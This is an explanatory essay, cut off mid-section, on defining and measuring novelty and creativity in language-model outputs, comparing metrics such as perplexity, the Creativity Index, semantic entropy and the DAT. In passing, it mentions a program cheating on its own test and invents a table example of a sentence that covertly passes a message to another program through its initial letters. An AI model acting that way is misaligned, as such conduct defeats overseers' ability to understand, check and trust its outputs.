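# Judging novelty and creativity in AI outputs when predictability and human norms also count

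## What do novelty, creativity and predictability mean here?

An AI output is novel when it differs from some set of existing things. Most psychologists define creative work as both novel and valuable. Researchers measure these properties with automatic scores, human readers and, increasingly, other language models. The measurements matter outside the study of art and invention because developers train models partly on ratings of the models' answers and also want the models to behave predictably. How far predictability conflicts with creativity depends largely on how each is defined.

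Suppose the prompt "write a metaphor about time" gets three answers. The first is "Time is a river, ceaselessly flowing, carrying us along its currents." A language model wrote that sentence, and *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) quotes it in a study of how similar such models' answers are. The other two answers are invented. One calls time a pickpocket, because you feel nothing and notice the loss an hour later. The other is "gravel seventeen beneath the however trombone".

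Neither novelty nor familiarity is the same as quality. Most readers would probably prefer the pickpocket to both the familiar river and the trombone string, which it's unlikely anyone has written before. Rarity alone can't explain that preference, because "Time is a stapler" is at least as rare and has little merit. The pickpocket works because years do go missing the way wallets do, so the comparison still makes sense when you think it through. The river can also be a good choice, since someone choosing a reading for a funeral may want exactly the comparison that every mourner already knows.

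### The standard definition and Boden's additions

Psychologists usually judge such cases by the standard definition of creativity, under which a creative product is original and effective. Runco and Jaeger set it out in a 2012 article of that name. Kim and Runco, in *Quantifying the Standard Definition of Creativity*, report that the article is still the most-cited paper in the *Creativity Research Journal*. Runco co-wrote both papers, but the citation count is easy to check. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Creativity* (2023) lists alternatives to "effective", including "useful", "worthwhile", "fit" and "appropriate to the task at hand", and "value" can stand for all of them. The trombone string and the river each meet only one of the two conditions, since the string has no value and the river has very little novelty.

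Kant made much the same point in 1790. He wrote that because "there can be original nonsense", works of genius must also be exemplary, fit for others to learn from. This is the common reading of the passage, though the philosophers Alison Hills and Alexander Bird dispute it.

The value condition has drawn more argument than the novelty condition. Critics point to things that are new and clever but not good, such as creative accounting that cheats investors or an ingenious murder. Berys Gaut answers that a creative thing need only be good of its kind, so a new method of torture can qualify if it is effective. Hills and Bird reject even this weaker requirement. They imagine an elaborate torture device that kills its victims before they have suffered much, and they would still call it creative. Gaut's version is more useful for judging AI outputs because a grader can usually tell what kind of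 thing the prompt asked for. But it allows an output to be both creative and harmful, since a program that finds a new and effective way to cheat on its own test meets both the novelty and value conditions.

The philosopher Margaret Boden, who wrote at length on creativity and computers, says a creative product must be new, surprising and valuable. Something can be new without being surprising, as tomorrow's bus timetable may be. Boden ties surprise to the process that generates the idea, and she distinguishes three kinds of surprise.

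Combinational creativity puts old ideas together in a new way, as when someone gives a horse wings, or when Niels Bohr compared the atom to the solar system. Exploratory creativity works inside what Boden calls a conceptual space, a set of elements plus the rules for combining them, and finds something the rules already allowed. Her example is Dickens's description of Scrooge, which puts six adjectives and an "old" before "sinner". English grammar sets no limit on adjectives, but few writers use so many. Transformational creativity changes the rules, so it can produce things that were previously impossible rather than just unlikely. Schoenberg dropped the requirement that a piece of music begin and end in the same key, and Lobachevsky dropped Euclid's fifth axiom.

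The pickpocket metaphor is plainly combinational. The trombone string is harder to place, because it breaks the rules of English grammar and so would count as transformational on a loose reading of the term. But Lobachevsky gave up one axiom and kept the rest, which left a geometry in which people could still prove theorems. The trombone string gives up nearly everything at once, and nobody could write the next line in the same manner and know whether they had got it right.

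Boden also distinguished P-creative (psychologically creative) ideas, which are new to the person who has them, from H-creative (historically creative) ideas, which are new in all of history. Every H-creative idea is also P-creative, but not the other way round. A student who rediscovers an old philosophical position is still creative, as Newton would be even if Leibniz had invented calculus first. Maria Kronfeldner explains that both count as creative because they didn't copy.

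"New to its maker" is hard to apply to a language model. The nearest equivalent is probably "absent from the training data", but outsiders can rarely search that data, and it's unclear whether a close paraphrase should count as present. Kronfeldner's test is no easier to apply, since we can't tell from the sentence alone whether the model reproduced it or put it together from parts. Some philosophers also require that an agent made the thing on purpose, a condition that psychologists mostly leave out.

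### New compared with what?

All of these distinctions depend on the comparison set, as the pickpocket metaphor shows. It is fresh compared with ordinary conversation, but in English poetry it is a small variation on Milton, who called time "the subtle thief of youth" in the 1630s. Compared with the answers of other AI models, it is almost stock. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) put the prompt to fifteen models fifty times each. A river appeared in 80.5% of the 750 answers and a pickpocket in 16.4%, mostly inside lists of several metaphors. A reader who sees one answer and a grader who has read all 750 can therefore reach different but correct judgments of the pickpocket's novelty.

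The choice of comparison set can also determine how strong a research finding looks. Jiang and colleagues studied whether models' answers to open-ended prompts are too similar. They used an embedding model to turn each answer into a long list of numbers, then compared pairs of answers by cosine similarity, which is close to 1 when the two lists point in nearly the same direction. Many pairs of answers to the same prompt scored above 0.8. Their baseline was pairs of answers to different prompts, which score around 0.1, so 0.8 looks very high by comparison.

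Schaeffer and colleagues replied that this standard is too easy to beat, because two answers to one prompt share a topic, a language, a rough length and a chatty register even when their ideas differ. So they measured pairs of answers that gave different ideas for the same prompt, such as a river and a thief. The median similarity was 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20% and 32% of those pairs passed 0.8. By that comparison, a good part of the apparent sameness comes from answering the same prompt. But the pairs in the original study passed 0.8 two to three times as often as the different-idea pairs, so the shared prompt doesn't account for all of it.

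Neither study includes the most important comparison, a set of answers from people. Humans have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, so a model that keeps doing it may have narrowed the range of human expression or may be repeating it faithfully. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot with crowdworkers but left out the results because they suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

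Novelty also depends on how finely one describes the output. A metaphor has a subject (here, time), a vehicle (what the subject is compared to) and a ground (what the comparison claims). All the river answers count as one answer when sorted by vehicle, but Schaeffer and colleagues found 49 different claims about time among them when sorting by ground. One answer in Jiang and colleagues' collection begins "Time is a river with no bridges", which uses a familiar vehicle but adds something a little newer. Whether that counts as novel depends on the level at which the grader sorts answers, and the text doesn't determine which level to use.

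### Four things "predictable" can mean

"Predictable" and "conforming" are at least as slippery as "novel". People who want AI outputs to be predictable may want any of four things.

They may mean that the output is statistically typical, so that a model gives it a high probability or it turns up often in a pool of answers. The river is typical in this sense.

They may mean that the output agrees with people, either by matching the answer people usually give or by matching what people like. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that most people will complete "as busy as a" with the same word, so a model that does the same isn't malfunctioning. But people can also like answers they wouldn't give. Many readers would enjoy "pickpocket" as an ending to that phrase, though they would never have written it themselves.

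They may mean compliance, that the output follows the instruction and the conventions of the form. A typical answer fails to comply more often than one might expect. The prompt asked for "a metaphor", but 132 of Schaeffer and colleagues' 750 answers offered several to choose from. All 132 came from five of the fifteen models, one of which offered several 86% of the time. That is the typical answer for that model, but on a strict reading it departs from the instruction.

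For oversight, predictability may also mean that the person responsible for the system can tell in advance what it will do, or at least what result it will produce, and can afterwards understand the output and the reasons for it. This sense matters most for safety and is the easiest to confuse with typicality.

| Answer | Typical of models? | Agrees with people? | Follows the instruction? | Foreseeable and understandable to an overseer? |
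|---|---|---|---|---|
| River | Yes | Yes, it's a usual human answer | Yes | Yes |
| Pickpocket | Much less so | Probably, as a matter of taste | Yes | The kind of answer is foreseeable, the word isn't; easy to understand |
| Menu of stock metaphors | For a few models | Depends on the reader | Not strictly | Yes |
| Random words | No | No | No | No |
| River sentence whose initial letters pass a message to another program | Nearly | Yes | On its face | No |

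The bottom row is an invented case. Its sentence could please a reader and be close to the most common answer, yet the overseer would still not know what it was for. The pickpocket example is the reverse, because the word is unlikely but its purpose is clear once you read it.

An old objection to wanting both foresight and creativity is that creative work has to be spontaneous to some degree. Kronfeldner and Gaut both hold this view, on the grounds that if you could see the whole result at the start, you would already have it and have nothing left to create. That seems right, but it concerns the maker's knowledge of the particular result. An overseer can know that one harmless sentence about time is coming without knowing which, and that may be enough foresight in such a case. It is harder to say whether such loose foresight is enough when the output is software or a plan of action.

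### Probability, sampling and training

Typicality is the only one of the four senses with a ready-made numerical measure. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. For example, after "Time is a", a toy model might allow only three continuations: "river" with probability 0.80, "pickpocket" with 0.16 and "gravel" with 0.04.

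The surprisal of a token is the negative logarithm of its probability, measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2. The three words have surprisals of about 0.3, 2.6 and 4.6 bits. "Gravel" has the highest surprisal, but the score doesn't show that it is the worst of the three.

The perplexity of a whole text is the exponential of its tokens' average surprisal. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2026) describes it as the exponential average unexpectedness of the tokens under the model. If every token in a ten-token sentence carries 2 bits, the average is 2 and the perplexity is 2² = 4, which means the text was as hard to predict as a series of choices among four equally likely tokens. A sentence with nine easy tokens of 1 bit each and one startling token of 11 bits also totals 20 bits, so its perplexity is also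 4. A sentence that is mildly odd throughout can therefore have the same perplexity as a plain sentence with one bold word.

Which token the model writes depends on how one samples from the probabilities. The main control is temperature, T. The sampler raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. At T = 1 nothing changes. At T = 0.5 the toy model writes "river" 96% of the time. At T = 2 the shares are roughly 60% for "river", 27% for "pickpocket" and 13% for "gravel". Raising the temperature from 1 to 2 therefore produces the better metaphor, "pickpocket", more often, but its share less than doubles while the share of the nonsensical "gravel" more than triples.

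A second control, top-p, limits this. It keeps the most probable tokens until their probabilities add up to a chosen total and discards the rest. With top-p at 0.9 and the temperature back at 1, the toy model keeps "river" and "pickpocket" and can never produce "gravel". Jiang and colleagues sampled at temperature 1.0 and top-p 0.9, and later studies of the time metaphor have largely kept those settings so that their results are comparable.

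The probabilities come from training, which has two main phases. Pretraining on a very large body of text produces a base model, which continues documents but doesn't reliably answer requests. So to get metaphors from base models, Fortier, Chen and West's *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (2026) had to give them the start of a document to continue ("Here is a metaphor about time: time is"). One small base model, Llama 3.1 8B, produced comparisons to things ranging from a rubber band to a worm.

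Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant. In the open models that Fortier and colleagues followed through this process, the first stage is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers to instructions. Direct preference optimisation then trains the model on ranked answers to favour the higher-ranked ones. The last stage is reinforcement learning, which in these models rewards verifiably correct outputs. Each stage changes the next-token probabilities, so "pickpocket" can be likely before a stage and unlikely after it. A perplexity figure therefore means little unless the reader knows which model produced it and at what point in its training.

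The last tool is the AI judge, a language model that scores or compares outputs in place of a human reader. Tutone and colleagues, for instance, had one rate short stories on eleven qualities, including surprise, value and creativity, and compared its ratings with those of human readers. An AI judge is repeatable and easier to obtain than a panel of people, but, as Tutone and colleagues note, using one assumes that it can evaluate as humans do.

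That assumption matters more for some tasks than for others. Schaeffer and colleagues also used a language model, Claude Fable 5, to read their answers, but only to label content, never to rate quality. It recorded what each answer compared time to and what the comparison claimed, and in a separate round it sorted answers by their core idea. If the model records that an answer compares time to a river, anyone can check that label against the text. When a separate instance of the model labelled 100 of the answers blind, the main comparison it named was always among the earlier labels. But a creativity rating of 4 out of 5 can be checked only against the opinions of human readers, which vary with what they have read and what they like.

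## How do automatic metrics measure originality?

Most automatic originality metrics replace a reader's opinion with a count or a distance, so running the same metric on the same text with the same settings gives the same number. These metrics may compare a text with a large body of existing writing or with other answers to the same prompt, or they may compare the words within a single answer with each other. Bayesian surprise instead measures how much reading the text changes an observer's beliefs.

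### Comparison with a body of text

An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words. The simplest corpus metric is the share of a text's n-grams that never occur in a reference corpus, such as a model's training data. Suppose a model writes "Grandmother always said time is a river of unpaid bills", and the corpus contains "said time is a river of" but no 5-gram from the sentence that extends beyond that run. Two of the sentence's six 5-grams lie inside the run, so 67% of its 5-grams are new. All four of its 7-grams are new, so it scores 100% at n = 7.

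The Creativity Index is meant to avoid relying on a single n, so it averages a measure called L-uniqueness over a range of lengths L. L-uniqueness is the share of words that belong to no matching run of L words or more. In the grandmother sentence, six of the ten words lie inside the match, so L-uniqueness is 0.4 at L = 5 and L = 6. From L = 7 upwards it is 1, because the match is only six words long. The sentence therefore scores 0.6 over L = 5 to 7 and 0.83 over L = 5 to 11.

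A sentence with no matches would score 1 on either range, so the gap between the two sentences shrinks from 0.4 to 0.17 when the range gets wider. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation*, report the same problem with real texts, where the difference between two cases can vary by a factor of two depending on whether L runs to 7 or 11. (The index was invented by a different team, whose first author is also called Lu.) A Creativity Index score therefore means little without the range and corpus used to calculate it.

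Both metrics treat a phrase as either present or absent. The infini-gram method instead gives each word a probability based on how often it follows its context in the corpus:

P(word | context) = count(context followed by word) ÷ count(context)

The context is the longest run of preceding words that occurs in the corpus. If the text reads "Grandmother's time is a thief" and the corpus never contains "Grandmother's time is a", the method drops the first word and counts what follows "time is a". This shortening is called backoff. If "time is a" occurs 10,000 times and "thief" follows it 100 times, "thief" gets a probability of 0.01.

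The perplexity of an expression of N words then follows as before, except that the probabilities come from counting rather than from a neural network:

perplexity = (P₁ × P₂ × … × P_N)^(−1/N)

Suppose "time", "is" and "a" have probabilities of 0.001, 0.1 and 0.1. "Time is a thief" then has a perplexity of 10^(7/4), or about 56. If "pickpocket" follows "time is a" once in the 10,000 cases, "time is a pickpocket" has a perplexity of about 178. But if "stapler" also follows it once, "time is a stapler" has the same perplexity. A word that never follows its context has a probability of zero, which would make the perplexity infinite, so any implementation must replace zero with some other value.

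### Unseen phrases and professional writers

Saakyan, Kim and colleagues (2025) checked this kind of perplexity against the judgment of 26 professional writers recruited from Master of Fine Arts programmes and the freelance platform Upwork. Their paper, *Death of the Novel(ty)*, appeared at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference.

The researchers used OLMo (7 billion parameters, trained on 2.6 trillion tokens) and OLMo-2 (32 billion parameters, trained on 4.2 trillion tokens) because anyone can search these models' training data. Half of the material was human writing, fifty passages of about 400 words from fiction in the *New Yorker*. Each model then wrote 25 passages of similar length from summaries of those stories. Three writers examined each passage using close reading, a technique from literary criticism in which the reader studies small pieces of a text to understand the whole.

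For each pre-marked expression the writers recorded three judgments: whether it made sense on its own, whether it made sense in context (the study calls this pragmaticality), and whether it was novel. An expression counted as creative only if one writer said yes to all three. With a small follow-up on newer models, this produced 8,618 annotations of 2,783 expressions. (Saakyan and colleagues' abstract on the conference site gives 7,542.)

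Expressions with rarer wording were more likely to be rated creative. Each standard deviation increase in log perplexity multiplied the odds of a creative rating by about 1.96. If a typical expression had a 5% chance of being rated creative, one that was a standard deviation rarer would have about a 9% chance. But about 91% of the annotations in the top quartile of n-gram novelty didn't rate the expression creative. The metric also missed good phrases made of common words. About a quarter of the creative expressions had below-average perplexity, and 8% were in the lowest quartile. One of them, from a human story, reads "That's the bottom of the heart, where blood gathers." A writer praised its physical vividness and foreshadowing, which n-gram counts can't measure.

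The 91% figure is less damning than it looks because creative expressions are rare everywhere. The writers marked only about 7% of expressions as novel overall, so a creative rate of 9% among the rarest phrases is roughly what one would expect from a metric that is only mildly informative. Perplexity can still help someone pick out phrases worth reading.

The writers also often disagreed about which expressions were creative. The study reports an agreement score of 0.78 for novelty, using a version of the kappa statistic that assumes a rater guessing at random would say yes half the time. But two raters who each marked 7% of expressions at random would agree 87% of the time and score 0.74. So the writers agreed only slightly more than they would have by chance, given how rarely they rated an expression novel. The disagreement also shows in the top quartile, where 21% of the distinct expressions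 struck at least one writer as creative, but only 9% of the individual annotations were creative ratings. Some of the metric's apparent errors are probably differences of taste between writers.

The finding about context is more specific to language models. Saakyan and colleagues took the expressions that made sense on their own and tested whether rarer ones were less likely to fit the passage. They found no relation in the human stories, which were by published authors. In OLMo's text, each standard-deviation increase in perplexity cut the odds of fitting by about 16%, and in text from OLMo-2, the larger and newer model, by about 38%. A developer who rewarded either model for n-gram novelty alone could therefore expect more phrases that don't fit.

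In the follow-up, GPT-5 and Claude 4.1 wrote five passages each, and four of the writers read them. The odds that an expression counted as creative were about half as high for either model as for humans. The confidence intervals for these odds ratios run from about 0.28 to 0.94, so the true gap could be large or slight. Rarer phrases again seemed to fit their context less well, but the effect was not statistically significant. Nobody outside the two companies can search the models' training data, which is needed to measure n-gram novelty properly. Both models date from 2025 and have several successors.

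Saakyan and colleagues also compared the Creativity Index with an AI judge. They gave GPT-5 a few examples and had it list the novel expressions in pairs of passages, one by a trained author and one by a language model. Three expert writers had already stated which passage in each pair they preferred. Both scores predicted the experts' choices, with an odds ratio of 1.66 for the index and a slightly higher 1.88 for GPT-5's count. Adding the index to the count did not improve the prediction. Because every pair contained one human text and one machine text, a score could predict the preferences well just by distinguishing between the two.

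### Comparison with other answers to the same prompt

A corpus metric can be misleading when a model gives every user the same unusual idea. A second kind of metric therefore collects several answers to the same prompt and measures how much they differ. *NoveltyBench* (2025) is a widely used example. According to *Thinking Outside the (Gray) Box* (2025), a model answers each prompt ten times at temperature 1.0, a small trained classifier groups equivalent answers, and the novelty score is the number of groups. The benchmark has 100 hand-picked prompts and another 1,000 from a collection of real user conversations.

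Deciding which answers are equivalent is the hard part. *Creative Preference Optimization* (2025), which also used the benchmark, explains that two answers count as different only if a user who had seen one would still gain something from the other. The benchmark's creators labelled 1,100 pairs of answers this way to train the classifier. Ten metaphors for time made up of eight rivers, a thief and a stapler would score 3 if the classifier treats all the rivers as one idea.

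But the score would also be 3 for four rivers, three thieves and three staplers, which is a more varied set. Semantic entropy captures that difference. Tan, Choy and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Creativity Evaluation of Language Models Across Open-Ended Tasks*, adapted it from earlier work on detecting false statements by language models. They had a model solve problems one step at a time. At each step:

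1. The model writes ten candidate next steps.
2. A second model sorts them by meaning, putting two candidates together if each implies the other.
3. The probability of each candidate is the product of its tokens' probabilities, and the probability P(c) of a group c is the sum over its members.
4. The semantic entropy is H = −Σ P(c) log P(c), summed over the groups.

Three groups with probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 have an entropy of 0.92 bits, while probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 give 1.57 bits. If all ten candidates paraphrase the same idea, they form a single group and the entropy is zero, however different their wording.

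Tan and colleagues tested semantic entropy on 50 problems from MacGyver, a set of tasks that call for unconventional uses of everyday objects. Three people compared models in pairs and chose the one with the broader range of ideas. Semantic entropy agreed with the majority choice at a kappa of 0.56, compared with 0.49 for average cosine similarity between answers and 0.34 to 0.37 for measures based on shared or repeated words. Grouping answers by meaning, as semantic entropy does, therefore helped, but its lead over cosine similarity is modest for a test of 50 problems and three models.

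High entropy is also ambiguous. In the original work on false statements, a model that spread its probability over many meanings was probably guessing. Tan and colleagues argue that the same spread can reflect exploration when a prompt has many good answers. That's reasonable for a request for metaphors, but many tasks fall between factual questions and open-ended requests. A model that doesn't have the information to fix a leaking pipe may propose ten different repairs, and its entropy would be high. Tan and colleagues therefore score task fulfilment separately.

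Counting groups and computing entropy both describe a set of answers, so neither shows which answer is unusual or in what respect. *GENIE* (2026) scores a single story against an explicit population of other stories, one feature at a time. Its features for fiction are agent (roughly, the characters), perspective, plot, setting, social atmosphere and style. A language model writes questions about the prompt, such as where the story takes place, and assigns each question to a feature. It then answers the questions for every story. For a target story and a question q, the score is the average dissimilarity between the target's answer and the population's answers:

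G(target, q) = (1 ÷ number of population stories) × Σ dissimilarity(target's answer, population story's answer)

The score for a feature is the average over its questions. Suppose a story sets a stock plot on a submarine. Its setting differs from those of three comparison stories by 1, 1 and 0.7, and its plot differs from theirs by 0, 0.2 and 0.1, so it scores 0.9 on setting and 0.1 on plot. A single score for the whole story would fall near the middle, and readers couldn't tell from it that only the setting was unusual.

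*GENIE* compared 4,500 target stories by 18 language models with a population of 3,404 stories by 21 other, mostly older models. Another language model rated the dissimilarities. Its ratings matched those of human annotators about as well as the annotators matched each other (0.66 against 0.59 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement). The scores also rose when an edit changed a feature and stayed level when a paraphrase changed only the wording, as they should if they measure ideas.

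Two design choices limit what a high *GENIE* score means. Models wrote every story in the population, so a plot that is a cliché in human fiction but rare among models would count as novel. *GENIE* also removed incoherent stories before scoring, because nonsense would have scored artificially high.

### Distance in meaning

The Divergent Association Task, or DAT, needs neither a corpus search nor other people's answers. Jay Olson and colleagues introduced it in 2021 as a quick test for humans. The participant lists ten nouns that are as different from each other as possible. The scorer takes the first seven valid words, which form 21 pairs, and looks up each word's embedding:

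DAT score = 100 × average over all pairs of (1 − cosine similarity)

If the list had only three words, with pairwise similarities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the distances would be 70, 80 and 90, and the score would be their average, 80. Scores usually fall between 50 and 100. Each word is compared only with the others on the same list, so a list can score very well even if thousands of people have written the same one. People's scores correlate with their scores on older creativity tests, such as the Alternative Uses Task, in which participants think of unusual uses for a common object.

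*Probing the "Creativity" of Large Language Models* (Chen and Ding, 2023), an early test on language models, found that GPT-4 outscored 96% of humans when it always chose the most probable next word. The largest comparison so far is *Divergent creativity in humans and large language models* (Bellemare-Pepin, Lespinasse and colleagues, 2026), published in *Scientific Reports* in January. It compared 500 lists from each model with those of 100,000 volunteers from five English-speaking countries who had taken the DAT online. Half of the volunteers were women, and a fifth came from each of five age groups.

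GPT-4's average score was above the human average, and the average for Google's GeminiPro was statistically indistinguishable from the human one. At the highest temperature, 1.5, GPT-4 averaged 85.6, higher than 72% of the human scores. In a wider set of models released between January 2023 and June 2025, several beat the average person, but none beat the average of the top half of people.

That last comparison puts the models at a disadvantage. The top half consists of people whose lists scored well, so its average reflects some luck as well as ability, while each model's average includes its bad lists. Comparing the best half of the human lists with the best half of each model's lists would be fairer. The study does support the narrower conclusion that by mid-2025 a typical list from a strong model was at least as spread out in meaning as a typical person's.

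It also found that the models repeated words across lists far more often than people did, which is more revealing about originality. "Microscope" appeared in 70% of GPT-4's lists and "elephant" in 60%. GPT-4-turbo, a later version that scored lower, wrote "ocean" in more than 90% of its lists. The most common human word, "car", appeared in 1.4%. The average DAT score doesn't measure this repetition, so a model that wrote the same good list 500 times would get the same average as if it had written it once.

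The newest models in that study were more than a year old by October 2026. Zhuo, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Language Models Show Diminishing Returns in Divergent Creativity*, tested 35 models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4. They scored all ten words, or 45 pairs, and used the average score of 26,585 people, 80.86, as the human benchmark. Larger models tended to score higher, but the gains shrank as the models grew. The study used estimated sizes for the GPT and Claude models because the companies don't publish them, but the pattern held without those models.

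Random words score even higher on the DAT. In *Beyond Divergent Creativity*, Nakajima, Zuiderveld and Pezzelle (2026) drew 500 sets of ten random nouns from WordNet, a large database of English words. None of the model families they tested scored higher than the random nouns at any temperature. Most models also improved when the prompt explicitly told them to maximise their DAT score.

The embeddings may be part of the reason. The standard DAT uses GloVe, a system that learns from how often words occur near each other. GloVe's vectors partly reflect how common a word is, which can inflate the distances for rare nouns, and WordNet has many of them. But Nakajima and colleagues instead used SBERT, an embedding model that is less sensitive to word frequency, and the random nouns still scored higher.

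Randomly chosen words score well on the DAT mainly because the test rewards unrelated words, and two nouns drawn at random from a big dictionary are seldom related. A person who has just written "dog" will think of "cat" and must notice the connection and reject it. The DAT is informative about people because they find it hard to ignore such associations, which a random number generator doesn't have. The score also doesn't measure value, since no noun is inappropriate when the instructions set no topic. Nakajima and colleagues therefore proposed a conditional version in which the words must also relate to a cue.

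Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues checked whether the models were producing arbitrary lists. Every model scored higher with the DAT instructions than with the plain request "make a list of 10 words". This shows that the models responded to the instructions, but it doesn't answer the objection, because a plain request for words doesn't produce a random sample of the dictionary.

Semantic distance can still be a good measure of novelty, but researchers go wrong when they report it as creativity. In *Automating creativity assessment with SemDis*, people responded to a noun with a verb, and raters scored the responses. Semantic distance correlated almost perfectly with the novelty ratings but only moderately with the creativity ratings.

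### Change in an observer's beliefs

Bayesian surprise measures how much an observation changes what the observer believes. Laurent Itti and Pierre Baldi developed it in the 2000s and tested it on the eye movements of people watching video. One starts with a set of hypotheses h, each with a prior probability P(h), and uses Bayes' rule to work out the new probabilities after the observation:

Bayesian surprise = Σ P(h | observation) × log₂ [P(h | observation) ÷ P(h)]

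This quantity is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the old beliefs to the new ones, and it is zero if nothing changes.

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 90% chance that the writer of a metaphor is conventional and a 10% chance that the writer is inventive. A conventional writer would end "Time is a" with "pickpocket" 2% of the time, and an inventive one would do so 30% of the time. After reading "pickpocket", the reader should raise the probability that the writer is inventive to 62.5%, which gives a Bayesian surprise of about 1.2 bits. If either writer would use "gravel" 0.1% of the time, "gravel" has a surprisal of about 10 bits, more than twice that of "pickpocket". But its Bayesian surprise is zero, because reading it doesn't change the reader's beliefs about the writer. Television static is the classic example, since each frame is almost impossible to predict but the viewer learns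 nothing from it.

Bayesian surprise seems to suit an originality metric because it gives credit for the pickpocket and none for the trombone string, but the result depends on which hypotheses the reader starts with. Suppose the reader also allows a 1% chance that the program is broken, taken from the "conventional" share, and thinks a broken program would write "gravel" a fifth of the time. "Gravel" now raises the chance of a fault to about two-thirds, which gives a Bayesian surprise of about 3.5 bits, well above that of "pickpocket". An answer can change a reader's beliefs a great deal because the program has failed or because the answer is false but persuasive. For an open-ended story, there is also no obvious list of hypotheses to start from.

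### Where the metrics disagree

If these methods measured the same quality, they should rank the same texts in roughly the same order. Lu and colleagues tested this in three domains. They compared 150 human story plots with 150 by language models, 573 unconventional solutions to practical problems with conventional ones, and 513 accepted ICLR 2024 submissions with 513 rejected ones that had similar soundness and presentation scores. They treated the first group in each pair as the creative one. The measures included the Creativity Index, perplexity and syntactic templates, which are common sequences of parts of speech such as determiner, adjective, noun. A text with fewer templates counts as more original.

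| Metric | Story plots: human / AI | Solutions: unconventional / conventional | Papers: accepted / rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creativity Index (higher = more original) | 0.72 / 0.53 | 0.76 / 0.75 | 0.71 / 0.71 |
| Perplexity (higher = more original) | 7.03 / 7.36 | 13.98 / 14.11 | 8.62 / 8.50 |
| Texts with a common template (lower = more original) | 77.3% / 96.7% | 38.7% / 31.9% | 54.6% / 63.2% |

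The Creativity Index separated the two groups of story plots by about three standard deviations but was nearly useless in the other two domains. Perplexity ranked the groups slightly in the wrong order for plots and solutions, and its scores for the two groups overlapped heavily in all three domains. Templates separated the groups for plots and papers but not for solutions. All of these metrics measure only the wording, so they can miss the difference between a clever way to open a tin without a tin opener and a dull one if both are described in equally plain sentences.

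The labels are also partly responsible for the poor results. When plots count as creative because humans wrote them, a metric can succeed by detecting machine prose. Conference acceptance is a rough guide to originality, even with soundness and presentation held constant. Six graduate students who judged a sample of pairs agreed with the labels 73% of the time, so a metric that matched human opinion perfectly would still have missed some of them. That disagreement can't explain why the Creativity Index was 0.71 for both groups of papers.

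Metrics can also disagree about the same texts. Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues scored film synopses by the average distance in meaning between their words, and human synopses scored higher than the models'. They also measured how hard each text was to compress, treating less repetitive text as more varied, and human synopses scored lower. The effect of model size depends on the metric too. Zhuo and colleagues found that DAT scores rose with size and then levelled off, while Tan and colleagues found that semantic entropy stayed flat or fell as models got larger or newer.

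The broadest comparison, *CreativityPrism* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), tested 17 models on nine tasks with twenty metrics, which it sorted into quality, novelty and diversity. Models that did well on quality usually did well on diversity, but novelty correlated only weakly with either, and a model's novelty in one domain poorly predicted its novelty in another. Hou and colleagues suggest this is because each task defines novelty differently. In their mathematics task, for example, a solution is novel if it differs from the reference solutions supplied with the problem, while in the Alternative Uses Task a novel answer is an unusual use for a bottle. They also count the DAT as a measure of diversity, although Nakajima and colleagues call the same calculation novelty.

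## How can novelty and quality be scored together?

A grader who has a novelty score and a quality score for every output still needs a rule for deciding which output is best. Researchers have used four: multiply the two scores, take their harmonic mean, require a minimum quality and then rank by novelty, or keep the scores separate and report a Pareto front. Even with the same scores, the best output can differ depending on the rule.

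### The four rules on one example

Suppose we score three outputs for novelty and quality, each from 0 to 1. Output A is well made but familiar (novelty 0.2, quality 0.9). Output B is moderately novel and moderately good (0.6 and 0.6). Output C is very unusual but mostly fails at its task (0.95 and 0.2).

Novelty and quality can be combined as a product, novelty × quality, or as a harmonic mean, 2 × novelty × quality ÷ (novelty + quality). Both are zero when either score is zero, so a string of random words with novelty 1 and quality 0 scores 0. A plain average would give that string 0.5, close to A's 0.55.

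A quality gate drops every output below a minimum quality and ranks the rest by novelty alone. A Pareto front selects outputs without ranking them. It excludes any output for which another is at least as good on both novelty and quality and better on one, and keeps the rest. A fourth output with 0.5 on each would be excluded because B scores higher on both.

| Rule | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
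| Product | 0.18 | 0.36 | 0.19 | B |
| Harmonic mean | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.33 | B |
| Gate at 0.2, then novelty | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.95 | C |
| Gate at 0.5, then novelty | 0.2 | 0.6 | Out | B |
| Pareto front | On it | On it | On it | None |

The product and the harmonic mean agree here, but the harmonic mean penalizes an imbalance between novelty and quality more. An output with novelty 0.95 and quality 0.3 has a higher product than one that scores 0.5 on both (0.285 against 0.25) but a lower harmonic mean (0.46 against 0.50).

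Choosing a rule therefore means deciding how much oddity to tolerate. To tie with B, C would need a quality of 0.38 under the product and 0.44 under the harmonic mean. Under a gate, C wins whenever it passes, so the result depends on the threshold. A threshold of 0.7 leaves only A. The scores don't determine which threshold is right. Someone collecting ideas for a party can set it low, since a bad idea takes only a few seconds to read, while someone who wants instructions for wiring a plug should set it high.

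### The harmonic mean and older open models

Padmakumar, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring LLM Novelty As The Frontier Of Original And High-Quality Output*, take the harmonic mean of a quality rating and the share of n-grams missing from the model's training data. They call the result "novelty", though under the standard definition it is closer to a creativity score. The figures below are from the paper's first version, *Beyond Memorization*, which tested OLMo and Pythia, older open model families that are far weaker than current models.

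Each model answered 250 prompts from each of three tasks: finishing a simple children's story, writing one line of verse that follows an instruction, and solving MacGyver problems. GPT-4o rated the quality of each answer from 1 to 5, and the researchers rescaled the ratings to a range of 0 to 1.

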